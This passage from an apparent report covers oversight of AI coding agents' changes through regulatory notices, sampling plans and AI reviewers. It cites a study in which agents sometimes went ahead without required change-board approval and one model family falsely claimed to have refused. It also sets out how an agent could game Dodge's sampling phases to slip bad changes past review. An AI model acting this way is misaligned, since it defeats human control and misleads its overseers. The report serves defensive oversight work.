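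In April 2025, FedRAMP's *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* proposed ending most of these approvals, calling the process a "devastating bottleneck". FedRAMP argued that it raised costs, held back security improvements and encouraged providers to run separate versions of their services for the government. It also objected to one agency blocking an improvement that other agencies could use. These complaints are plausible, but the draft gives no information on how long approvals took or how many harmful changes officials had stopped. In a memo that FedRAMP quotes in *Significant Change Notifications*, the White House budget office had also instructed it to use processes that don't require the government's approval in advance.

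*Delivering Significant Change* (FedRAMP, 2026) reports that FedRAMP's board voted in February 2026 to support wide use of notices in place of requests for approval. Switching was optional, and FedRAMP hoped that most providers certified under its older route, Rev5, would switch by the end of the year. The rules it published in June 2026 make the switch compulsory. Providers must follow them from 1 January 2027 to keep their certification, although those under Rev5 have a grace period until June 2027.

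### The 2026 notification rules

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) has the provider classify each potentially significant change by answering a series of questions. The provider stops at the first answer that settles the category.

| Order | Question | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the change significant at all? | A new colour for a button is not | Nothing further if the answer is no |
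| 2 | Does it alter the service's certification class? | Moving the entire service to another class | Get a new assessment |
| 3 | Is it routine and recurring? | Ordinary patches and bug fixes | Make the change without formal notice |
| 4 | Is it transformative? | Moving large amounts of federal data to another data centre | Give notice before and after |
| 5 | None of the above, so it is adaptive | A larger than normal new feature | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |

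A transformative change needs four notices. The provider announces its initial plans at least 30 business days before it starts and its final plans at least 10 business days before. It sends another notice within five business days after finishing, and a last one within five business days after checking the result. It must also update its user guides and similar documents within 30 business days after finishing.

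Each notice explains the change, the reason for it, its category and its effect on customers. It also includes the timetable, a copy of the impact analysis, and the approver's name and title. The old change request contained almost exactly the same information, but agencies can no longer use it to stop a change. For an adaptive change, they may receive the notice two weeks after the change is finished.

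The provider must keep records of how it classified its changes and show them to FedRAMP on request. It must also keep 12 months of past notices in human-readable and machine-readable (JSON) form. In an emergency it may make even a transformative change without notice, but it must supply all the paperwork afterwards.

The final rules also give the independent assessor less power. The 2025 draft prohibited a transformative change unless the assessor agreed to it, and required assessors to report providers that broke the rules. The final rules recommend but do not require an assessor's review before a transformative change, and only for security decisions that a person needs to check.

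FedRAMP may still require a particular provider to wait longer than the normal notice period, to submit significant changes for prior approval, or both, under a formal corrective action plan or another agreement.

Most changes made by coding agents would probably count as routine. FedRAMP's examples of routine work include normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle, and it accepts that such changes are often fully automated. A provider could merge 30,000 routine changes a day without sending any notices.

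Some of the tests for the categories depend on how much work a change takes, which is a poor guide when agents do the work. One of FedRAMP's examples of an adaptive change is a feature that takes several weeks to develop. If an agent writes the same feature in an afternoon, the provider may be tempted to call it routine, even though its effect on security is the same. FedRAMP also says that routine changes happen regularly, but agents can make almost any kind of change regularly. The provider asks whether a change is routine before asking whether it is transformative, so if it wrongly classifies a change as routine, it won't notify the government.

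### Quarterly reports from stock exchanges

In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed Regulation SCI, a set of rules for the computer systems of stock exchanges, clearing agencies and large trading venues. The proposal would have required these firms to give 30 days' written notice before each material change. The final version, the SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014), replaced these notices with quarterly reports.

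The SEC had expected 60 material changes a year, but the exchange operator BATS replied that there might be as many as 60 a week, or over 3,000 a year. Other firms objected that they made small changes often, and that filing a notice for each one would push them towards fewer, larger changes, which they considered riskier. They also feared that a 30-day wait would delay repairs. The firms had an interest in lighter rules, but the FCA's later finding that small, frequent releases tend to go better is consistent with their argument.

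Under the final rule, which FindLaw reproduces, a firm reports to the SEC within 30 days after the end of each quarter. The report covers material changes in the previous, current and next quarters, so one due on 30 January describes changes from October through June. The SEC learns about most planned changes in advance, but no change has to wait for a report. The firm sets its own criteria for which changes are material, and these must be reasonable.

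Some firms worried that the SEC would use notices to block changes. The SEC answered that its staff would not use the reports to approve or delay changes under Regulation SCI, and that the reports were mainly meant to keep it informed, not to prevent disruptions. It also expected quarterly reports to better show when many small changes added up to a material one. It rejected a suggestion that firms only keep records and produce them on request, because it wanted a current picture of each firm's systems.

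### Certified update processes for vehicles

Carmakers work under a mixture of process inspection and prior approval. Authorities approve a type of vehicle, including systems such as its brakes and steering, before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, adds a certificate for the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning the procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), notes that authorities enforce this regulation through audits, unlike conventional vehicle rules.

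UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish edition of the regulation, sets out what the manufacturer has to be able to do. It must:

- identify every version of the software in an approved system
- find out which other systems an update affects
- pick out the vehicles that should receive it and confirm that it is compatible with them
- determine whether it affects anything that the vehicle's approval depends on
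- protect updates from tampering and test the code properly

The authority or its technical service also tests a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has done what its documents describe. For each update, the manufacturer records its purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the manufacturer sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can check at any time whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements, and withdraw the certificate if it does not.

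Some updates still need approval. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), from an Indian test agency, reproduces a UN working group's steps for handling updates. If an update doesn't affect whether any approved system complies with the rules, the manufacturer can install it without contacting the authority. If it might, the manufacturer must first apply to extend the existing approval or get a new one. A repair to the music player could therefore go out the same day, while an update that changes how the car brakes may have to wait. The manufacturer decides which case applies, and the authority later audits a sample of its records.

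This test suits agents better than some of FedRAMP's tests do, because it depends on what an update affects and not on how long the update took to write. But it is only as reliable as the manufacturer's knowledge of its own software. ICAT accepts that any process is limited in how far it can trace the effects of one system on another, and a manufacturer that doesn't notice that an update affects the brakes won't apply for approval.

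An authority may also have to rely on a certificate from someone else's audit. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a German complaint from March 2026 about a case in which one authority issued the certificate and another approved the vehicle. Germany said this caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and proposed that one authority do both. The UK replied that a management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, so the proposal would have huge consequences for companies that deal with several authorities. It suggested that the authorities exchange information instead.

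### The FDA's precertification pilot

The FDA went further and tested whether a developer's quality record could replace part of the review of its products. It began its precertification pilot in 2017 with nine companies that make medical software. The agency would appraise a company's general practices, give its devices a shorter review, and monitor how they performed in use. It concluded in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) that this approach was not practical under existing law.

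The law limited how the FDA could test the new approach. A US agency needs permission from the White House budget office to collect the same information from ten or more companies or people, so the FDA accepted only nine participants. It could formally use the new approach only through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device, so few products were available to test. Any special requirements it set for one of these devices would have applied to all later devices that were substantially equivalent, including those from companies it had never appraised. It also couldn't demand information that the law didn't already require. The companies volunteered a good deal, but the FDA had trouble combining it into a consistent method.

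Some of the problems would have remained even with a new law. The FDA found that an appraisal of the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for higher-risk and novel ones. It wasn't ready to say which low-risk devices could rely on an appraisal alone. Short summaries of the appraisals raised more questions for its reviewers than they answered. The early appraisals had no criteria fixed in advance, so their results were too vague to support decisions.

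The FDA did learn from the pilot that measurements of whether a company's processes worked over time were more informative than its written procedures. It identified 250 indicators and metrics, in categories that included complaints, defects and rollbacks. An inspector of coding agents could similarly learn more from the revert rate than from a document describing how the agents are supposed to work.

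The pilot doesn't settle whether good developers can safely skip some reviews, because it covered nine volunteers and few devices, and every device still went through the ordinary review. Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves another attempt with more support from Congress. Three months after the FDA's report, Congress changed the law to introduce the predetermined change control plan, but the FDA authorises each plan for one device at a time.

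### When the models behind the process change

A certificate describes a process as it was when the inspectors saw it. Suppose a carmaker's agents write its software updates, and the company replaces the model behind them every three months. During a three-year certificate, the company would use 12 models, and the inspectors would have seen one. It might also change the agents' prompts and tools every week.

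How much this matters depends on what the model does. If it only writes code, and every update has to pass tests that agents can't edit, a worse model will mostly have more updates rejected, although a few more bad ones will pass by luck. If the model also decides whether an update could affect the brakes, replacing it changes one of the controls that the authority certified.

Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to report any change that affects the relevance of its certificate, and the authority then decides whether to make new checks. The regulation doesn't specify whether a new AI model counts as such a change. The sensible reading is that it does if the model makes decisions within the certified process. FedRAMP's examples leave a similar gap because they cover AI models that a provider adds to its service, but not the models that write the service's code. Two providers could therefore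 replace the same coding agent, and only one might report it.

A new model also makes the firm's track record less useful. Ten thousand changes without a serious incident are good evidence about the model that made them, but not about its successor. A firm with a high volume of changes can build a new record quickly. At 40 changes a day, it would take a week and a half to collect the 300 clean changes that point to an incident rate below 1%, and at 30,000 a day it would take about five minutes.

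Slow faults, such as a mistake in monthly statements, would still take up to a month to show. If the firm gives each new model a month of closer human review and replaces the model every three months, it will spend a third of its time under closer review. A firm that can't sustain this has to change models less often or accept finding slow faults late.

The firm can shorten this period by putting each new model through change control. It could run the old and new models on the same past tasks, including some where the correct decision is to ask for approval, and have people examine the differences. It should also record which model, prompts and tools produced each change, so that if a fault appears, it can find other changes made in the same way. A regulator could inspect the firm's procedure for replacing models instead of any particular model. The findings would stay relevant for longer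 because the procedure should change less often than the models.

### What a regulator can do with thousands of notices

Even if nearly all changes are routine, agents could generate more notices than officials can read. Suppose a cloud provider makes 30,000 changes a day and one in a thousand is adaptive. That produces 30 notices a day, which would take five hours to read at ten minutes each. An agency that used 20 such services would need 12 or 13 full-time staff just to read the notices.

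Software can do much of the sorting, which is presumably why FedRAMP requires the notices in JSON. It can pick out notices with no named approver, providers that declare unusually many emergencies, and several services that changed the same component in the same week. It can't determine from a notice whether the description, which an agent may well have written, is accurate. A provider that sends few notices may have made few significant changes, or it may have classified too many changes as routine. To find out, FedRAMP has to request the classification records and compare some of them with the actual changes.

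Notices after the fact also come too late to prevent the first harm. In the ten business days a provider has to report an adaptive change, its agents could make another 300,000 changes. Under Regulation SCI, an unplanned change made just after one quarterly report may not appear until the next, about three months later. The SEC said that preventing disruptions was not the main purpose of these reports. They are more useful for tracing the cause of an incident or noticing that a firm's changes keep going wrong. Late notice is therefore acceptable for a change the firm can undo, but not for one that could leak confidential records, because a leak cannot be undone.

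FedRAMP requires early notice of transformative changes, but agencies have little power to act on it. The 2025 draft advised providers to make such changes opt-in for agencies where possible, but the final rules omit this advice. An agency can raise objections during the six weeks before the change starts. If the provider goes ahead anyway, the agency can stop using the service, but few agencies could move their data and staff to another service in that time.

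FedRAMP's strongest sanction is its power to restore prior approval. A provider that relies on agents has good reason to classify its significant changes honestly, because it would lose a lot if they had to wait for an official again. The threat is credible only if the government still has people who can review changes. Officials who have only received notices for several years will have had little practice, and if several large providers needed corrective plans at once, the approval queue would return with fewer experienced people to work through it.

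## Checking a sample of changes

When a regulator receives more notices than its staff can read, or a firm has more changes than its reviewers can examine, it can check a random sample. A sample can't replace approvals where a law such as DORA requires them for every change, but it can show how well the approvals are working, whether they come from automated tests, AI reviewers or hurried people.

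### How large the sample has to be

Suppose a share r of all changes is bad and a reviewer picks n changes at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − r of being good, so the chance that all n are good is (1 − r)^n. A firm that wants 95% confidence that the bad share is below r needs a sample so large that a bad share of r would give a clean result at most 5% of the time. Setting (1 − r)^n equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives:

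n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − r)

For a limit of 1%, ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is just over 298, so the firm has to review 299 changes and find nothing wrong. For a limit of 0.1%, it has to review 2,995.

Sampling suits high volumes because the formula doesn't depend on the total number of changes. It assumes an unlimited number, so a firm can review slightly fewer changes than the formula gives. For the 1% limit, a firm needs to review about 258 out of 1,000 changes, about 297 out of 30,000, and never more than 299.

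At ten minutes each, 299 reviews take about 50 hours. A firm that makes 30,000 changes a day could review a sample of that size every day with six or seven full-time reviewers, whereas reviewing every change would take 625. A firm that makes 140 changes a day gains less, because it takes more than two days to make 299 changes. It could spread the sample over a month, but it might then learn of a problem up to a month late.

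Good processes often fail this test. If 0.5% of changes are bad, half the permitted share, a sample of 299 includes at least one bad change 78% of the time. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the AICPA's audit guide, shows that finding one bad change in a sample of 300 raises the upper limit on the share of bad changes from 1% to 1.6%. Finding one in a sample of 500 gives a limit of 1%. A firm that expects to find an occasional bad change should therefore plan for a larger sample from the start.

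### What a clean sample can miss

If 0.1% of changes are bad, 30,000 changes a day include 30 bad ones, or about 7,500 in a working year. Even if a sample of 2,995 changes contains no bad ones, there could still be almost that many, and the sample doesn't help anyone find them.

Sampling is even weaker against a single disastrous change. If one of the day's 30,000 changes would expose every customer's records, a random 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the firm would have to review 95% of its changes. A firm that can't accept even one such leak has to prevent it another way, such as reviewing every change to the code that controls access to customer data.

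### The samples auditors use

Auditors typically test a few dozen cases of a control that operates many times a day. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a comparison of seven large audit firms by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reports samples of 10 to 60 for such controls, with the extremes reserved for unusual situations. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015), an earlier survey of six international firms, found a range of 22 to 59. The formula also gives 22 and 59. A clean sample of 22 shows with 90% confidence that the control fails less than 10% of the time, and a clean sample of 59 shows with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time.

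If an auditor picks 25 of a company's changes and finds a valid approval for each, the upper limit on the share of changes without one is 11.3% at 95% confidence. At 30,000 changes a day, more than 3,000 a day could still lack a valid approval. Two of the firms in the FRC's review let auditors plan for one failure if they increase the sample from 25 to 40. One failure in 40 gives a limit of 11.4%, so the larger sample only makes up for the failure.

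These samples hardly grow with volume. For SOC 2 audits, Strike Graph, which sells compliance software, suggests in its *SOC 2 Type 2 population and sampling guide* that auditors test 45 or 60 items, depending on risk, when there are more than 365. A company with 400 changes a year and one with seven million could get a sample of the same size. This is statistically sound as long as customers understand that the result puts a limit on the failure rate and doesn't show that the control worked every time. Auditors also combine the sample with other evidence, so 11% is not their final estimate. But some may be choosing sample sizes by habit. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes concern about auditors who use identical sample sizes and procedures for clients with different risks.

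Strike Graph suggests testing a single case for an automated control. That makes sense for a repository setting that blocks every unapproved merge, provided nobody can switch it off. It makes much less sense for an AI agent, which can handle the same task correctly once and wrongly the next time.

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested this by giving nine models 20 office tasks in a simulated company and running each task many times. In one task, the agent had to stop and wait for a change advisory board's approval. Every family of models sometimes went ahead without it. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, did so in 5 of 32 runs. No task went wrong every time. An auditor who watched Opus 4.6 do this task once would have had an 84% chance of seeing no violation. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would need to watch 18 runs.

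### Dodge's plan for a continuous stream

A fixed daily sample takes as much work on a good day as on a bad one. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for factories that adjusts the amount of inspection to the results. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, reviews the plan and its many successors. Applied to code changes, it works like this:

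1. Review every change until i changes in a row are good.
2. Then review a randomly chosen fraction f and let the rest through.
3. On finding a bad change, fix it and return to step 1.

If a share p of the changes is bad, full review lasts for an average of (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) changes, and sampling lasts for an average of 1/(fp). Reviewers read all the changes in the full-review phase and a fraction f of those in the sampling phase. Dividing the number they read by the total gives:

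share reviewed = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

With f = 5%, i = 100 and p = 1%, full review lasts for about 173 changes and sampling for about 2,000, of which reviewers read 100. They therefore read 273 of every 2,173 changes, or 12.6%. The table covers other defect rates with the same f and i, for a firm that makes 30,000 changes a day.

| Bad changes submitted | Share reviewed | Full-time reviewers | Bad changes among those released |
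|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 34 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 79 | 0.87% |
| 2.5% | 39.8% | 249 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 562 | 0.5% |

The share of released changes that are bad peaks at about 1.5%, when 2.5% of submitted changes are bad. If more than 2.5% are bad, reviewers read so many of the changes that the released work improves. The plan removes few bad changes when few submitted changes are bad. If 1% are bad, about 260 bad changes a day are still released.

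With this protection, the number of reviewers the firm needs can rise from 34 to 562. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), which preserves an old US military standard, permits the plan only where enough staff are on hand to begin full inspection quickly. Until they can begin, the factory has to slow its production line. A software firm without spare reviewers would likewise have to pause its agents, so the plan would automatically hold them back when their work was poor.

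At 30,000 changes a day and a 1% defect rate, the firm would return to full review about 14 times a day. Hryniewicz considers this switching rule the plan's weakest point. A later version, CSP-2, returns to full inspection only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. It therefore responds more slowly to a sudden drop in quality, and ASTM doesn't allow it for critical defects, such as those that could injure someone. A customer may require inspection of every item for critical defects.

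The US military standard *MIL-STD-1916* gives the example of a factory that checks metal parts for a spot weld. Inspectors check every part until 116 in a row are good, restarting the count when the eighth part is defective, and then check one part in 48. After 200 clean samples, they check one in 68, and after production triples, one in 136. When they find a defect at part 16,290, they have inspected roughly 400 parts, about 2.5% of the total. They return to full inspection and now need 228 good parts in a row before sampling again. At higher volume, the standard thus allows inspectors to check a smaller fraction of parts but requires a longer clean run after a defect.

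### When the process changes

Dodge's calculations assume that the process is under statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman's *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* defines this to mean that every item has the same chance of being defective, and that this chance doesn't depend on whether other items are defective. Changes made by coding agents can violate both conditions.

A new model can suddenly change the share of changes that are bad. If reviewers sample 5% of changes, an average of 19 bad ones get through before they find one, whatever the new share is. How long it takes to find one depends on the volume of changes. If the bad share jumps to 10%, reviewers have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad change among the next 598 submitted. That takes about half an hour if agents submit 30,000 changes a day around the clock, but more than four days if they submit 140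 a day.

When a firm knows that the process is different, it should return to reviewing every change without waiting for a bad one. ASTM requires a return to full inspection after retooling, significant changes in materials or an interruption of more than three working days. Replacing the model behind the agents is much like retooling. Getting back to sampling would take at least 100 reviews, or about 17 hours of reviewers' time, which is manageable even if the firm changes its agents' prompts every week.

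Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still limits the share of bad changes without statistical control, but the limit is much weaker. In the worst case, the process produces only good changes during full review and only bad ones during sampling. With f = 5% and i = 100, each cycle then has 100 good changes followed by an average of 20 bad ones. Reviewers catch only the last bad one, and the other 19 make up 15.8% of the cycle, about ten times the 1.5% limit. Hryniewicz cites an analysis that attributes this to an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector, and the pattern is hardly realistic in a factory. But an agent could produce it deliberately if it could see which phase was active and had some reason to get bad changes through. The firm should therefore hide the phase from its agents and choose the sample only after they have submitted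 their work.

Agents that use the same model may also repeat the same mistakes. A random sample of one day's changes is still valid, because every change has the same chance of being selected, whether or not its fault is a repeat. But repeated mistakes make the sample less informative if reviewers save time by choosing 30 tasks and reading ten changes from each. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of changes per task and ρ is the correlation between them. Khurdi measured a correlation of 0.212 between repeated runs of the same task by the same model. If changes within a task were equally similar, 300 of them would provide only as much information as about 103 independent changes. Finding no bad changes in the sample would then put the upper limit on the share of bad changes at 2.9% instead of 1%. An advantage of shared faults is that engineers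 who find one can search all the other changes for it.

Dodge's limit on released defects holds only if reviewers work before release, when they can still fix what they find. If 5% of changes are bad, the plan cuts the bad share of released changes to 0.5%. Reviewing the same changes after release would leave it at 5% until engineers made repairs. A firm can keep some of the benefit by holding merged changes for a few hours before release. When ASTM's inspectors find a critical defect, they restart full inspection from the item after the last good sample. At a 5% sampling rate, reviewers following that rule would go back over about 19 unreviewed changes, which is far more useful if customers don't have them yet.

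### When reviewers miss defects

*An investigation of the effects of two types of inspector error* points out that classical sampling plans assume the inspector never makes a mistake. If reviewers catch only half of the bad changes they read, a clean sample of 299 puts the upper limit on the bad share at about 2%, not 1%. The firm would need 598 clean reviews to bring that limit back to 1%.

In Dodge's plan, careless reviewers also review fewer changes. If 1% of changes are bad and reviewers catch half of the bad ones they see, the share reviewed falls from 12.6% to 8%, because reviewers reach 100 apparently good changes sooner and stay in the sampling phase longer. They catch 4% of all bad changes instead of 12.6%. A manager who saw only the lighter workload might conclude that the agents had improved.

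ASTM deals with this by having a second inspector recheck some of the items that passed full inspection. If the second inspector finds a defect, the count of good items starts again and the supplier has to improve its inspection. If the second inspector finds another defect in the same period, the customer may stop accepting the product. The recheck works less well if both inspectors miss the same kind of fault.

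Planting defects gives a more direct measurement, because the firm knows how many there are to find. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) shows how to set up such a test. Its developers put 65 defects, one at a time, into copies of the project's software and ran each copy through automated checks and an AI code review. They did the same with 69 changes without planted defects, to see how often the checks rejected acceptable work. They also checked whether each rejection named the planted defect, since a reviewer can reject a bad change for an irrelevant reason. In a comparison of eight models, 295 of 308 rejections named the planted defect. Most of the objections to the changes without planted defects identified real weaknesses, so those changes were less clean than intended.

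A firm could test its human reviewers in the same way. Suppose it adds 50 planted defects to their normal work over a month and they catch 40. Their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. If they then found no bad changes in a sample of 299, the upper bound on the share of bad changes would be about 1.25%, or 1.5% if the true catch rate is 66%. The test takes about eight hours of review time, and the firm has to make sure that no planted defect can be merged.

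The accuracy of the result depends on which defects the firm plants. Obvious ones, such as a missing test, will make reviewers look better than they are. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 51% said they found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. A firm should therefore plant defects like those its agents have introduced before, including ones that earlier reviewers missed.

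### Sampling the riskiest changes more often

Auditors are more likely to select some items than others. All seven firms in the FRC's review let their staff test key items first, such as very large transactions or those with signs of fraud, and then sample the rest. Some methods also weight the sample by value, so a £10,000 invoice is a hundred times as likely to be chosen as a £100 one. A software firm could weight its sample of changes by a risk score like Meta's instead of by value.

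Suppose 300 of a day's 30,000 changes are bad and reviewers have time to read 300 changes. If they choose purely at random, they will find three bad ones on average. If the riskiest 5% of changes contain 26% of the bad ones, as in Meta's test of its language model, they could review 200 of those 1,500 changes and 100 of the other 28,500, and would find about 11 bad ones.

A firm can still use a weighted sample to estimate the share of bad changes among all 30,000 if it corrects for the weighting. Each bad change found in the risky group represents 7.5, because reviewers read one in every 7.5 changes in that group, and each one found elsewhere represents 285. Without this correction, dividing the 11 bad changes found by the 300 reviewed would give a bad share of 3.7%, when the true figure is 1%.

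Concentrating reviews on the risky group leaves the firm with weaker evidence about the changes it believes to be safe. If the firm finds no bad changes in its 100 reviews outside the risky group, up to 3% of the changes outside that group could still be bad, or about 850 a day. A firm that reviewed only high-scoring changes would have no evidence about the rest and might never discover that its risk score was wrong.

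Software should make the random selection. The FRC found that some auditors had recorded a sample as random when they had picked it haphazardly, without a fixed method. People who choose by eye tend to avoid items that look difficult, and in a codebase those may well be the changes that most need review.

A firm can also check whether its staff understand a sample of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors select pieces of research and development at AI companies and question the people responsible. One piece may include hundreds of commits and many pull requests. The staff would have to explain its design, results and weaknesses without help from an AI, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until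 they could.

If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, so Bodkin and colleagues suggest combining random selection with signs of risk, such as little evidence of human review. The audits are still a proposal. Staff could pass an audit despite having missed a faulty line of code, but someone who may have to explain a project next month has a good reason to read more of it now.

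### Checking every record

Some checks don't require a sample. A script can compare all of a day's 30,000 merges with their records and list every one that lacks an approval from a second account, a passing test or a link to a request. Manji did much the same for every merge at Bashi AI. The script finds every missing approval, whereas an auditor who finds none missing in a sample of 25 can only say that fewer than about 11% of all merges lack one.

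The FRC reports that some audit firms are starting to replace samples with software that analyses a client's complete data, and one firm expects sampling to become a last resort for some kinds of test. Poor data from clients makes this harder. Software firms may have the same problem, since only 20% of the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they log or audit what their agents do.

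A firm can have complete records showing that it followed its procedure and still have made unsound changes. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), researchers prepared a sound version and a defective version of each of 12 programming tasks. All 24 versions passed the formal checks, even though the researchers had concrete examples of the defects. An approval record is much weaker evidence than a formal proof. If an agent sets the bank's lending threshold to 666 instead of 660 and a hurried colleague approves it, every field in the record can be correct even though the threshold is wrong.

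The firm therefore still needs people to examine some of the changes themselves. It makes sense for software to check every record for problems such as missing signatures. Reviewers then have more time to run the sampled changes and compare the results with what the requester wanted, which software can't do by reading a record.

Records can also be wrong or incomplete. In Khurdi's tests, one family of models made the forbidden change and then reported that it had refused. Khurdi caught this by comparing the database before and after each run instead of relying on the agent's account. A firm can similarly compare the running software with the last release and trace each difference to an approved merge. This can reveal changes that are missing from the merge records and so could not appear in a sample of them.

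## Automated tests and AI reviewers

A firm whose people examine only a sample of its changes has to rely on machines to check the rest. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and Wang explains that the product's team has already moved most of the reading to machines too. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents.

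### How the Claude Code team checks a change

Suppose an engineer asks Claude to fix a bug in how the product saves its settings. Before anyone submits a pull request, Claude builds the program and runs the tests and a linter, which checks for simple errors and poor style. A second agent then reviews the change without seeing the conversation that produced it.

The pull request has to get through four more checks:

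- Required tests run on several platforms, and a single failure blocks the merge.
- Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the author sees only those that survive the vote.
- A separate AI review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
- A classifier rates the risk of the change and requires approval from no person, one or two.

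*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a critique by a developer who uses a similar process, reports that changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that define the automated checks need a person's approval. The team never counts an agent's approval as a person's, so it avoids the confusion at Bashi AI.

Agents often fix the problems a reviewer finds before the author gets back, according to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026). In one case, two agents took a pull request through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. This limit also gives a bad change fewer chances to pass by luck.

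An approved change enters a merge queue, where the checks run again on the latest version of the shared code with the change applied. The team then releases the new code to users gradually, behind a feature flag. If the code causes problems, the team can turn off the flag, revert the change or write another fix.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that an AI review takes about 20 minutes on average. That is slower than the ten minutes assumed for a person, but AI reviews can run in parallel. A firm with 30,000 changes a day would need about 417 of them running at any moment.

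### What the team's results leave open

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%, so the total number of reverts changed much less. Quality didn't collapse when people stopped reading most of the code. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the AI reviewers.

Anthropic is describing its own product, and it sells the same kind of review to others through Claude Ship. The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, that the team fixed with a new change, or that it hid by turning off a flag. The team published its figures on 15 October, when changes from late September had been in use for only a few weeks. Unless it counted reverts over the same number of days for each month's changes, the later changes had less time to be reverted.

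The team had no control group either. Better models or smaller changes could have lowered the revert rate even if the AI reviewers had caught nothing. A firm could learn more by having people also review a random sample of low-risk changes. If 1% of changes cause trouble when both people and machines review them, the firm would need about 7,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% with machines alone. The human reviews would take nearly 1,300 hours, or about a month's work for eight full-time reviewers, which a firm with thousands of changes a day could manage.

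### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The reviewer reported findings in 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with under 50. In one case it flagged a single changed line that would have broken a live service's login checks, and the engineer said they would have missed it.

A low rate of false alarms doesn't show how many faults the reviewer misses. The Claude Code team measures that by turning every past incident into a test case. The team keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the reviewer's score on these cases. This rule is sensible, but the cases include only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

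False alarms are more common elsewhere. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models systematically misjudge correct code as failing its requirements. In paddo's projects, about a quarter of a second model's findings were wrong. Claude Code's voting stage presumably removes many false findings before an engineer sees them.

A mistaken reviewer can do damage if it can rewrite the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models solve 116 programming-contest problems, then review their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer returned a final program, which the researchers ran against hidden tests.

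| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

Review helped the weaker authoring model a great deal but didn't help the stronger one. The reviewers couldn't run code, so a process that reruns the tests after every edit should catch many of the broken programs. Both models are also older than those in use by late 2026.

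### How much a second AI approval is worth

Separation of duties assumes that a second person can see what the author overlooked. In the Claude Code process, Claude writes most of the code and does all of the reviews, and paddo argues that five copies of a model share the same blind spots. If an agent at the bank reads "at least 660" as "more than 660", its reviewer may well read it the same way.

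The cost of shared blind spots is easy to calculate. If each of two reviewers misses a share q of the dangerous changes, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = q² + ρq(1 − q)

The table assumes that each reviewer misses 10% of 300 dangerous changes a day.

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Dangerous changes that both miss per day |
|---|---|---|
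| 0 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 9 |
| 0.56 | 6% | 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 30 |

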